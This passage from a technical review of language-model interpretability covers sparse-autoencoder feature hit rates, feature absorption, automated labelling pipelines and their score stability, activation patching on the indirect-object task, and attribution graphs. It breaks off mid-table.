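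The defence is also strongest in such a simple model, where a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues expect large activations to matter most in deeper models too, but they admit they have no conclusive argument for this.

A low score can also result from a flawed test. Another of their features responds to DNA sequences, but the program used to check it recognised only unbroken strings of the letters A, C, G and T. In the sample of disagreements they show, the text almost always did contain DNA, for example with a space between groups of letters.

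Programs can't recognise most concepts so easily, so for a broader comparison one of the researchers scored 412 bands of activation from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. Scores above 8 meant, very roughly, that the unit was quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. Higher bands of a feature's range fitted its interpretation better than lower ones. This is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons in this model. But the bands were evenly spaced, so the median of 12 gives a few strong firings as much weight as many weak ones, as in the later dispute.

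### New texts that resemble the old ones

These measurements don't show how often a feature fails to fire when it should. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure because it requires an unbiased set of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature fired strongly every time and was the most active feature on average. That is impressive for an SAE trained mostly to reconstruct activations, but an encyclopedia's opening sentence is about as clear a reference to the bridge as one could find.

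Tian and colleagues tested thousands of features on new texts written by a language model. They ran two million tokens of ordinary text through the model under study and collected 15 short excerpts that activated each feature, ten of them top examples and five from a sample weighted towards strong activations. GPT-4.1-mini read the excerpts and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's score is the share of these new texts that activate it.

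They left out written labels because, if a feature fails to fire on texts written from a label, either the label or the feature could be at fault. In early trials, giving GPT-4.1-mini an automated label as well as the excerpts made its texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a hit rate of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the texts that should have activated them. Twenty-three of these had a hit rate of 0.2 or less. The correlation between label score and hit rate was only 0.24.

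With ten texts per feature, some of the 82 features that scored 0.5 or less may have done so by chance. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true hit rate of 80% would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so chance cannot explain the 23 features that did. Eight features fired on none of the new texts, though Tian and colleagues suspect that for three of them, the relevant words appeared too early in the texts to have enough context before them.

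Tian and colleagues checked whether GPT-4.1-mini had simply written bad imitations. They showed human judges several real excerpts and one further text, without saying where that text came from. The judges rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as weakly related or unrelated. These samples are small, but the failed texts clearly resembled real examples much more than they resembled the unrelated ones.

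A feature might still respond to a detail in the excerpts that neither the human judges nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed. In that case, the feature is working properly but its apparent meaning is wrong. This would matter to someone trying to improve SAEs, but it would make little difference to an auditor, who reads the same excerpts, forms the same impression and expects the feature to fire.

SAEs with larger dictionaries had lower average hit rates: 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of SAE, and it persisted when they adjusted for how often features fire. At a given size, SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once had higher hit rates.

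All these figures cover only features that passed two filters. Each feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 excerpts from two million tokens, or about once in 130,000 tokens. It also had to fire on at least 90% of its excerpts after Tian and colleagues shortened them. The filters removed 51% of the features from SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this favours common features and features that need little context. A feature for planned deception or a planted trigger might well be rare and depend on a long conversation, so the filters would probably have excluded it.

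### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues had noticed that when one feature fails to fire on text it should cover, another often fires instead. In their random sample, their Arabic feature did not fire on "al-", the Arabic word for "the", in five places, and a second feature for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. Other features helped cover characters that the model reads as two tokens.

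Larger dictionaries often split one broad feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the SAE with a million features corresponds to two features in the SAE with four million and eleven in the SAE with 34 million. After splitting, each feature activates on a smaller share of the broad concept's examples, so anyone who keeps only the best match will miss more of those examples as the dictionary grows.

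Splitting a concept into fragments is manageable as long as the fragments have recognisable labels. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with two features for words that begin with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. Someone looking for "starts with L" would find both, and together they cover the concept better than either alone.

### Feature absorption

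Chanin and colleagues mainly study a less visible problem they call feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on certain examples because more specific features fire in its place.

An SAE's general feature can fail to fire on some examples of its concept when a more specific concept always comes with the general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an ideal SAE would fire two features on it, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". Suppose each has value 1 and their directions are at right angles. Training penalises the sum of the active values, which is 2 here. But the SAE could instead learn a "short" feature whose direction also includes the "starts with S" direction. By Pythagoras, this one feature reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. If the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short", the reconstruction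 is just as good and the penalty is 29% lower, so training favours this solution.

Chanin and colleagues first showed this in an artificial setting where they knew the true features. They created four features with perpendicular directions, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each, and trained an SAE with four units. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. They then made the second feature occur only when the first did, without changing how often it occurred. The SAE's unit for the first feature now fired only when the second was absent, and its unit for the second had absorbed the direction of the first. Since the second feature was present in a fifth of the cases where the first was, the first unit's hit rate fell from 100% to 80%. Its label coverage stayed at 100%, so reading the inputs on which it fired could not have revealed the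 problem.

They then looked for absorption in real language models, using a spelling task because the correct answer is always known. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word after showing it a few solved examples. For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's activations and found the SAE feature that best matched the probe. No SAE's features did as well as the probes, which is one reason for auditors to compare features with probes.

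In one sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines label coverage and hit rate, was 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word and a probe detected its first letter. Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

Feature 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally does, so it contributed about as much of the S direction to the model's activation.

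Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model used this contribution by switching off each active feature in turn and measuring how far the correct letter's lead over the other letters fell. Switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the S direction from the feature, switching off what remained of it had no significant effect. So the information that "short" starts with S had moved into a feature that anyone would label "short". Someone searching the labels for "starts with S" would find feature 6510 and have no reason to look at feature 1085.

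Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released. Changing the dictionary's size or the number of active features did not remove it. The first-letter features tended to have high label coverage and low hit rates in SAEs with few active features, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

### Training methods that reduce absorption

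Since the training penalty causes absorption, researchers have tried changing the penalty. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a term computed over a batch of inputs. For each feature, the method finds the other feature whose direction is most similar. For each of the two, it sums the squares of the feature's values over the batch and takes the square root. The extra penalty is the sum of the two results, multiplied by the squared cosine similarity between the directions.

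Chanin and colleagues use artificial features, including a general one and a more specific one. In a typical batch of 100 inputs, the general feature is present in 25, and the specific feature is present in five of those.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General feature fires on | 25 inputs, at 1 | 20 inputs, at 1 |
| Specific feature fires on | 5 inputs, at 1 | 5 inputs, at 1.41 |
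| Ordinary penalty (sum of values) | 30 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two square roots | 7.2 | 7.6 |

The ordinary penalty favours absorption, while the sum of square roots favours keeping the features apart. The cosine similarity strengthens this second effect. Without absorption, the two directions are at right angles, so the extra penalty is zero. With absorption, their squared cosine similarity is 0.5 and the extra penalty is 3.8.

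Jin and colleagues compared their method with three others on Gemma 2 2B, training each five times with about 65,000 features. Batch TopK, the ordinary method in this comparison, only limits how many features can be active across a batch. OrtSAE penalises similar feature directions. Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, each of which must rebuild the activation by itself. The absorption rate measures how often a first-letter feature is inactive while a feature for the specific word is active.

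| Method | Absorption rate | Label score | Fidelity to the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19% | 0.931 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 8% | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 7% | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 4% | 0.931 | 0.960 |

All three alternatives reduce absorption substantially. Jin and colleagues prefer their own method to Matryoshka because it reproduces the model's output more faithfully, but the difference in this comparison is small. An auditor who worries most about misses might reasonably choose Matryoshka. The gap between C2R and OrtSAE is no larger than the variation between training runs.

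The absorption rate varies by a factor of five across these SAEs, but their label scores are almost identical. An auditor who compared the SAEs by how well their labels predict firing, which is how most researchers score labels at scale, would miss this difference.

Less absorption in a spelling task doesn't guarantee fewer misses elsewhere. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as just one cause of low hit rates, and in their tests the hit rates of Matryoshka SAEs also fell as the dictionary grew.

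### A silent "harmful request" feature

When a "harmful request" feature has a low hit rate, the fact that it doesn't fire is weaker evidence that a conversation is harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor searches 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of which contain a harmful request, and the feature also fires on 1% of the harmless ones.

| Hit rate | Harmful conversations missed | Share of silent conversations that are harmful |
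|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0.05% |
| 80% | 200 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 800 | 0.8% |

Before the search, a random conversation had a 1% chance of being harmful. If the feature's hit rate is 80% and it doesn't fire, that chance falls to about 0.2%, which is useful evidence. If the hit rate is 20%, the chance barely changes when the feature doesn't fire. A good label doesn't tell the auditor which case applies, since some features with excellent labels in Tian and colleagues' test belong in the second.

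The table also treats misses as evenly spread over all harmful requests, but absorption would concentrate them in particular kinds. A feature with a hit rate of 80% might fire on every kind of harmful request except one, because a more specific feature fires on that kind instead. In that case, even thousands of conversations in which the feature doesn't fire would be no evidence about whether that kind of request is present.

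Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet could be related in this way. Templeton and colleagues found a general feature for harmful content, which fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse, and narrower features for biological weapons and scam emails. They did not measure whether the general feature fails to fire when a narrower one does. An auditor could check this by collecting known harmful requests of many kinds and recording every feature that fires on each, whatever its label. This would reveal absorbed cases only among the kinds of request the auditor included.

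Some concepts may have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion working features, and their largest had about 12 million. The SAE may still represent such a concept through a combination of broader features, much as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. An auditor looking for a single feature for that concept would miss the combination.

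## Labelling millions of features automatically

A program that labels millions of features needs a rule for picking the examples each label is based on, and that rule shapes every label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built such a program, mostly at the research group EleutherAI, and made it open source. They used it to test whether labels should come from a feature's top examples or from examples across its whole range of activation. The two kinds had similar average scores but tended to fail on different texts.

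### Forty examples and a short label

The program runs ten million tokens of text through a language model and records where each SAE feature fires. For each feature, it picks 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long, in which the feature fires. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, reads these excerpts with the activating tokens marked and writes a short label. A language model then tests the label on texts where the feature fires and texts where it doesn't.

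Rare features can drop out at the first step. In an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of a layer's features never fired in the ten million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. One reason is that the program splits the text into pieces of 256 tokens. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% of features never fired. Paulo and colleagues also expect 32-token excerpts to be too short for features that depend on a long context. Tian and colleagues' filters also disfavoured rare features and those that depend on a long context.

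Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling costs $200 per million features. This looks low, since just reading the 40 excerpts per feature would cost over $400 at the price per token they use for scoring. Either way, testing costs much more than labelling. Their cheaper main test costs about $5,900 per million features, using 100 texts per feature. Simulation, the method OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL's neurons, costs about six times as much even in its cheaper form.

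### Detection and fuzzing

In the two main tests, a language model answers yes-or-no questions. In detection, it reads a label and five texts and says which texts should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads texts with some tokens marked and says whether those tokens fit the label. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test. Paulo and colleagues prefer these questions to simulation because an SAE feature is almost always inactive, so predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly.

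A label can do well on one test and badly on the other. One label, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing because its feature fires on words such as "is", which are easy to recognise from the label. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because many texts contain such verbs and the label gives no way to tell which of them will activate the feature. This example shows why fuzzing isn't enough by itself, even though it agreed better than detection with human ratings of 81 labels (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.59).

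More effort at the labelling stage improved scores only a little. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with 10 examples, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60. On 100 features, labels written by people scored about the same as those written by Llama 3.1 70B or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Labels for an untrained SAE with random weights scored only 0.55 on fuzzing. This is a much clearer gap from trained SAEs than Korznikov and colleagues found with their partly trained ones.

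### Top examples or the whole range

For the main comparison, Paulo and colleagues used more than 500 features and tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that did not. They divided each feature's activations by strength into ten equal-sized groups and drew ten of the activating texts from each. Weak activations were therefore sampled in proportion to how often they occur, unlike in the evenly spaced bands used for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

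| Examples used to write the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random firings | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These scores are medians. For the embedding score, a small model measures how similar each text is to the label, and the score shows how well that similarity separates texts where the feature fires from texts where it doesn't. Labels from top examples did slightly better on this score and slightly worse on the other two. These gaps are small compared with the differences between features. For labels from top examples, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83.

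The averages hide a trade-off. Labels from top examples were better for recognising texts on which the feature did not fire. All labels did worse when the feature fired more weakly, but those from top examples declined faster. Paulo and colleagues describe this as higher specificity and lower sensitivity, meaning lower label coverage.

Because the test has equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts,

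detection accuracy = ½ × (label coverage + share of non-firing texts ruled out)

Two very different labels can therefore get almost the same score. Here is an invented example for a feature that fires on one text in 1,000.

| | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Label coverage | 50% | 60% |
| Non-firing texts ruled out | 96% | 88% |
| Detection accuracy | 73% | 74% |
| Hit rate in ordinary text | 1.2% | 0.5% |

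The broad label better describes what activates the feature, but the narrow label is more than twice as accurate at predicting where it will fire. Both hit rates are very low because of the base-rate effect, which a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts hides.

One hundred non-firing texts are also too few to measure this weakness. The broad label's hit rate would be about 6% if it wrongly fitted 1% of non-firing texts and 38% if it wrongly fitted 0.1%, but a test with 100 such texts would usually find at most one error in either case. Random non-firing texts are also easy to tell apart from firing ones, as in Goodfire's test, and Paulo and colleagues suggest using texts that activate similar features instead.

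Two of their features show how the choice of examples can change a label. One fires on the word "buffer", and its top examples led to a label about things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The other concerns food. Its top examples led to a clear label about leftovers, eating and serving, with a detection score of 0.89. With examples from the whole range, Llama missed the pattern and wrote a label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and the score was only 0.54.

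Neither rule is best for every feature. Since labels are easy to write, a pipeline could write one label with each rule and test both on new texts. Showing auditors both labels would be better still, because a large difference between them suggests that the feature's weak firings are unlike its strong ones.

### Scores that change with the test

Choosing between two labels by score only works if the scores are reliable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on roughly 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how far each feature kept its score:

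ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if every feature keeps the same score whatever the researchers change. It is near 0 if a feature's scores are no closer to each other than to other features' scores, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell lists the figure for Pythia first.

| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
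|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples (five draws) | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus (four) | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the label (two) | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label (original and three paraphrases) | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a label had little effect on detection or simulation scores, but drawing different examples from the same corpus changed them almost completely. In all five draws, one feature in Pythia received nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

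Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs. In this study, the design accounted for 3% or less of the variance in seven of eight comparisons and 15% in the other.

Small tests probably explain much of the instability. The detection test used only ten firing and ten non-firing texts, so changing one answer moved the score by 0.05. The features' detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 in each draw, so the test could hardly have ranked them reliably. With 200 texts, as in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, chance error would be about 0.03, much less than the spread between features.

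The draws also seem to have differed systematically. The average simulation score for Pythia's features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, and Apertus showed almost the same pattern across the five draws. Such shifts lower the ICC even if the ranking of features stays the same. But the ranking also changed, and the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. An auditor who used scores from one small test to choose which features to trust could have chosen a different set after running the test again.

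Larger tests would not remove the effect of the corpus on scores. Some of that effect may reflect real differences in a feature's behaviour, since a feature can respond to different things in code and in encyclopedia articles, as BERT's neuron 221 appeared to do in different kinds of text. However, scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two general collections of text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

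### One label for 101 features

A label with a high, stable score may still fit many features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted repeated labels in a public set of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. People had written all the labels, but only 235 were distinct. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns".

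McCann also measured how far a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to identify the feature. The average over all the features was 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features, but for "plural nouns" it was 6.7 bits.

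Detection cannot reveal the problem because it tests one feature at a time. If two features fire on the same test texts and have the same label, their tests are identical. McCann proposes comparing similar features instead, but has not yet run this test. A language model would read a feature's label and two texts, one that activates only that feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and choose the text that better fits the label. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5.

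McCann's less demanding proposal is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This would be easy to defeat, since changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty without adding information about the feature.

The 82% is probably higher than it would be for a random sample of features, because the set contains many related ones. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural nouns, subjects and verbs. Some repetition may also be harmless, because a model can represent the same concept in several layers. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat at least as often but did not measure them. These labels tend to be longer, so exact repeats may be rarer even where the meanings overlap. Still, an auditor who switched off one "plural nouns" feature and saw no effect would learn little about the other 100.

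### Four measures of a label

Another approach is to score several properties of a label separately. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether new texts written from the label activate the feature more than random texts do |
| Responsiveness | Whether real texts that fit the label activate the feature more than other real texts do |
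| Purity | Whether the feature's strongest activations occur only on texts that fit the label |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the labelled concept |

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula:

score = |2 × P(a fitting text has the higher activation) − 1|

The score is 0.8 if the fitting text has the higher activation in 90% of pairs, and 0 if it does in half of them. Purity is roughly label coverage averaged over many thresholds. Clarity is closer to the hit rate, since it starts from the label and tests whether the feature responds.

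One feature fires on the phrase "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Real texts that strongly activate the feature mention a belt, so responsiveness and purity are high. Clarity is low because most new texts about belts don't contain the phrase. The label is too broad, and looking at more top examples would not have shown this.

Puri and colleagues also examined labels for Llama 3.1 8B written by a model that other researchers had tuned for high simulation scores. Many of the labels had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Someone who kept only these labels would have kept units more likely than average to fire strongly on inputs their labels don't describe.

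The faithfulness score also has a winner-take-all step. Puri and colleagues try several strengths of intervention and keep the one that produces the most text about the concept. As with the Golden Gate Bridge intervention, the result may not hold at the feature's ordinary strength.

### Bad labels and bad features

A label may score low because it is poor or because the feature has no clear pattern to describe. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help people tell these cases apart, and applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, it displays 20 examples from across the activation range, labels from three language models, and each label's fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

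Three researchers each used the tool separately for about two hours. Each assigned final categories to at most about 100 features, and a classifier used their judgements to categorise the rest.

| Category | Share of features, by researcher |
|---|---|
| The labels fit | 45% to 51% |
| The feature has no coherent pattern | 43% to 46% |
| The labels miss a pattern that is there | 5% to 9% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | under 1% |

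If these figures are right, better labels would help with fewer than one feature in ten, and most of the failures come from the SAE. But the classifier performed poorly. Kim and colleagues compared the results with careful judgements of 233 features that one of them made with help from an AI model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features were unusually hard, so the classifier may have done better on the others.

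A rule that used only scores, with default thresholds, identified just 10% of the features without a coherent pattern and passed 58% of them as well explained. The three researchers identified 67% to 87%, but they also accepted fewer of the features whose labels did fit than the rule did.

Some features in the "no coherent pattern" group may have a pattern that the examples don't show. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the group could include features with several meanings, and features that are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature of the second kind, also in Gemma 2 9B. The texts that activate it have no simple description, but when it is active the model tends to produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6. In the same layer, features with low fuzzing scores were slightly more likely to have effects that a language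 model could describe. A pipeline that labels features only from input texts would probably miss these effects, whether the texts activate the features strongly or weakly.

Two features can be misleading even when both labels fit. In the study, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. A researcher noticed this only by comparing the two features' examples side by side.

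### Which examples current pipelines use

Published pipelines still differ in the examples they use to write labels.

| Pipeline | Examples behind each label |
|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Top five |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Several parts of the range |
| Puri and colleagues, 2025 | Top examples |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | 40, from several parts of the range |
| *Circuit Insights*, 2025 | 100, from 20 parts of the range |
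| van der Ben and colleagues, 2026 | Top ten in most experiments |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 20, from four parts of the range, for one of three labelling models |

Sampling from the whole activation range is therefore well established but not universal. *Circuit Insights* reports that most earlier pipelines use top examples. It considers this sensible for neurons, whose activations are often noisy, but argues that SAE features should be sampled more widely because they are supposed to have one meaning throughout their range.

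Its own sampling rule gives each firing a weight of 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of firings in the same part of the range. A part with 10,000 times as many firings as another is then only about 2.5 times as likely to supply the first example, which keeps the many weak firings from crowding out the few strong ones. The method also labels each group of similar examples separately before combining the results, which may help avoid vague labels like the one for the food feature.

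People who look up a label may not know which method produced it. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, hosts labels that Puri and colleagues describe as based on top examples. EleutherAI has also worked with the site to release labels from its own pipeline. Van der Ben and colleagues want researchers to report the corpus, the number of examples and how they chose them, the number of random draws, the labelling model and at least one measure of stability. If that information is missing, an auditor can still compare the label with a few dozen randomly chosen firings, most of which will be weak.

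## Attribution in a name-completion task

Attribution methods trace a model's output back to the internal parts that contributed most to it. Researchers often test these methods on the indirect object identification task, in which a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is clearly "Mary", the name that appears only once, and even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, almost always gets it right.

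GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Wang and colleagues worked out how the model does the task, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) summarise their findings in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. A few heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads, called name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the end of the sentence.

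Researchers find such heads by activation patching, which copies a value from one run of the model into another. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in their names and measured the correct name's lead, which is the model's raw score (logit) for that name minus its score for the repeated name. Patching in the output of head 9 in layer 9 restored 102% of the gap in this lead between the two runs. Two other name movers restored 32% and 11%, while a fourth head moved the lead in the wrong direction by 54% of the gap. Reporting only the top head would have identified the largest contributor but missed a head with a substantial opposite effect.

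### How much of the activation the name features carry

Munigety then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the activations at the last token in layer 9. The 2,000 training prompts combined 16 names, seven places and seven objects. To find how much of an activation a few features can rebuild, Munigety used this measure:

share explained = 1 − var(h − ĥ) / var(h)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction from the chosen features alone, and var is the variance across 500 new prompts. Anything that is the same in every prompt adds nothing to the variance.

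Munigety chose the features in two ways. The first kept the most active features on each prompt. The second drew on a fixed list of 15 features that respond much more to a name when it is the right answer than when it is the repeated name.

| Number of features | Most active on each prompt | From the list of name features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 84% | 21.2% |
| 15 | – | 30.7% |
| 20 | 95% | – |
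| All 1,024 | 99.7% | – |

Reporting only the most active feature would leave out three quarters of the variance. Munigety also concludes that the features people would interpret as carrying names cover less than a third of what the activation encodes.

The two columns are not directly comparable, though. Each name feature responds mainly to one name, so probably only one or two of the 15 are strongly active on any given prompt. This would explain why the second column rises steadily, by about two percentage points with each added feature. If so, the 30.7% is closer to a result for one or two active features than for 15.

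Variance also differs from causal importance. Suppose one part of an activation is always 10 or −10, another is always 1 or −1, and later layers use only the second. The first part has 99% of the variance and no effect on the output. So the gap between 30.7% and 99.7% does not mean that the name features explain only a third of the model's choice. Much of the remaining variance may reflect the place and the object, which have no bearing on the right name. Still, with so much variance left over, "this activation represents Mary" is a very incomplete description, and an auditor who stopped there would not know what else the activation contained.

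Removing features is a better test of what they do. When Munigety switched off a single name feature, the correct name's lead fell by an average of 0.67, from about 3.8, on prompts whose answer was that feature's name. The lead hardly changed on other prompts. Switching off all 15 name features lowered the average lead from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model was still right 98% of the time. Munigety takes this as evidence that the model has redundant ways of doing the task. But if only one or two features are active on each prompt, switching off all 15 has little more effect on a given prompt than switching off the feature for its answer. A stronger test would switch off every feature that carries a particular name.

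The most selective features were not the most important. The feature for "Sid" was about 320 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but removing it lowered the lead by only 0.34. For "Jane", the ratio was 19 and the effect was 1.16. Across ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that high selectivity goes with low importance. It does not support ranking features by selectivity, which assumes that more selective features are more important.

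The results also depended on the prompts. When Munigety reworded the sentence, the ten features still fired reliably, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. On new names such as Anna and Peter, the most active features were three that had not made the list.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few of the numbers in an activation become extremely large on certain tokens, often the first one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines ten models and reports that these large values caused a single direction to hold 70% to 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers. This makes the share of variance explained a poor guide to how much a sparse autoencoder has captured.

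Suppose the activations have 890 units of variance, of which 889 lie along the dominant direction. An SAE that rebuilds this direction perfectly but misses a third of the one remaining unit still explains 99.96% of the variance. These are roughly the figures for the model Qwen-2.5-7B, whose SAEs left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. In general, if the dominant direction has a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost exactly, then

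unexplained share outside the direction ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

Ranking features by how much damage their removal does is no more reliable. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features by this test had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

This happens because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. It can use one feature that points along that direction, or several that point only partly along it and whose other parts cancel out. Each training run finds a different combination. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that was not along the dominant direction did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. An auditor who studied these features would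 mostly learn how one SAE happened to divide up a large signal.

One remedy is to train the SAE on activations without the dominant direction and add that direction back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Another is to penalise the total size of the entries, as early SAEs did, which raised the share in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%. Munigety's SAE had such a penalty, so its features may well be stable. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction is weaker, about nine in ten of the top features recurred without any correction.

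### Attribution graphs

A list of important features does not show how they work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output token. It builds on *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which traces a computation backwards by finding what activated each feature, then what activated those causes.

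The method first replaces the model's neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts a block of neurons' output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute directly to every later layer. With these features in place of its neurons, a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly but without high confidence.

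To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the remaining differences by adding error nodes. The graph then has four kinds of node: active features, input tokens, possible output tokens and errors. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. The edges entering a feature add up to its total input, so the graph is a complete account of what activated it. However, nothing leads into an error node, and nobody can read what it stands for. It marks a place where the features failed to capture what the model computed.

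Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node to add up to 1. To get a node's influence on the output, they multiply the values along each path between the two and add up the results. If feature A supplies half of feature B's input, and B supplies 40% of the output's input, the path from A through B counts for 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and the amount of behaviour explained falls by only 20%.

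Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for a prompt where the model completes an acronym. "Completeness" here is the share of the input to important nodes that the graph accounts for, and anything pruned counts as error.

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
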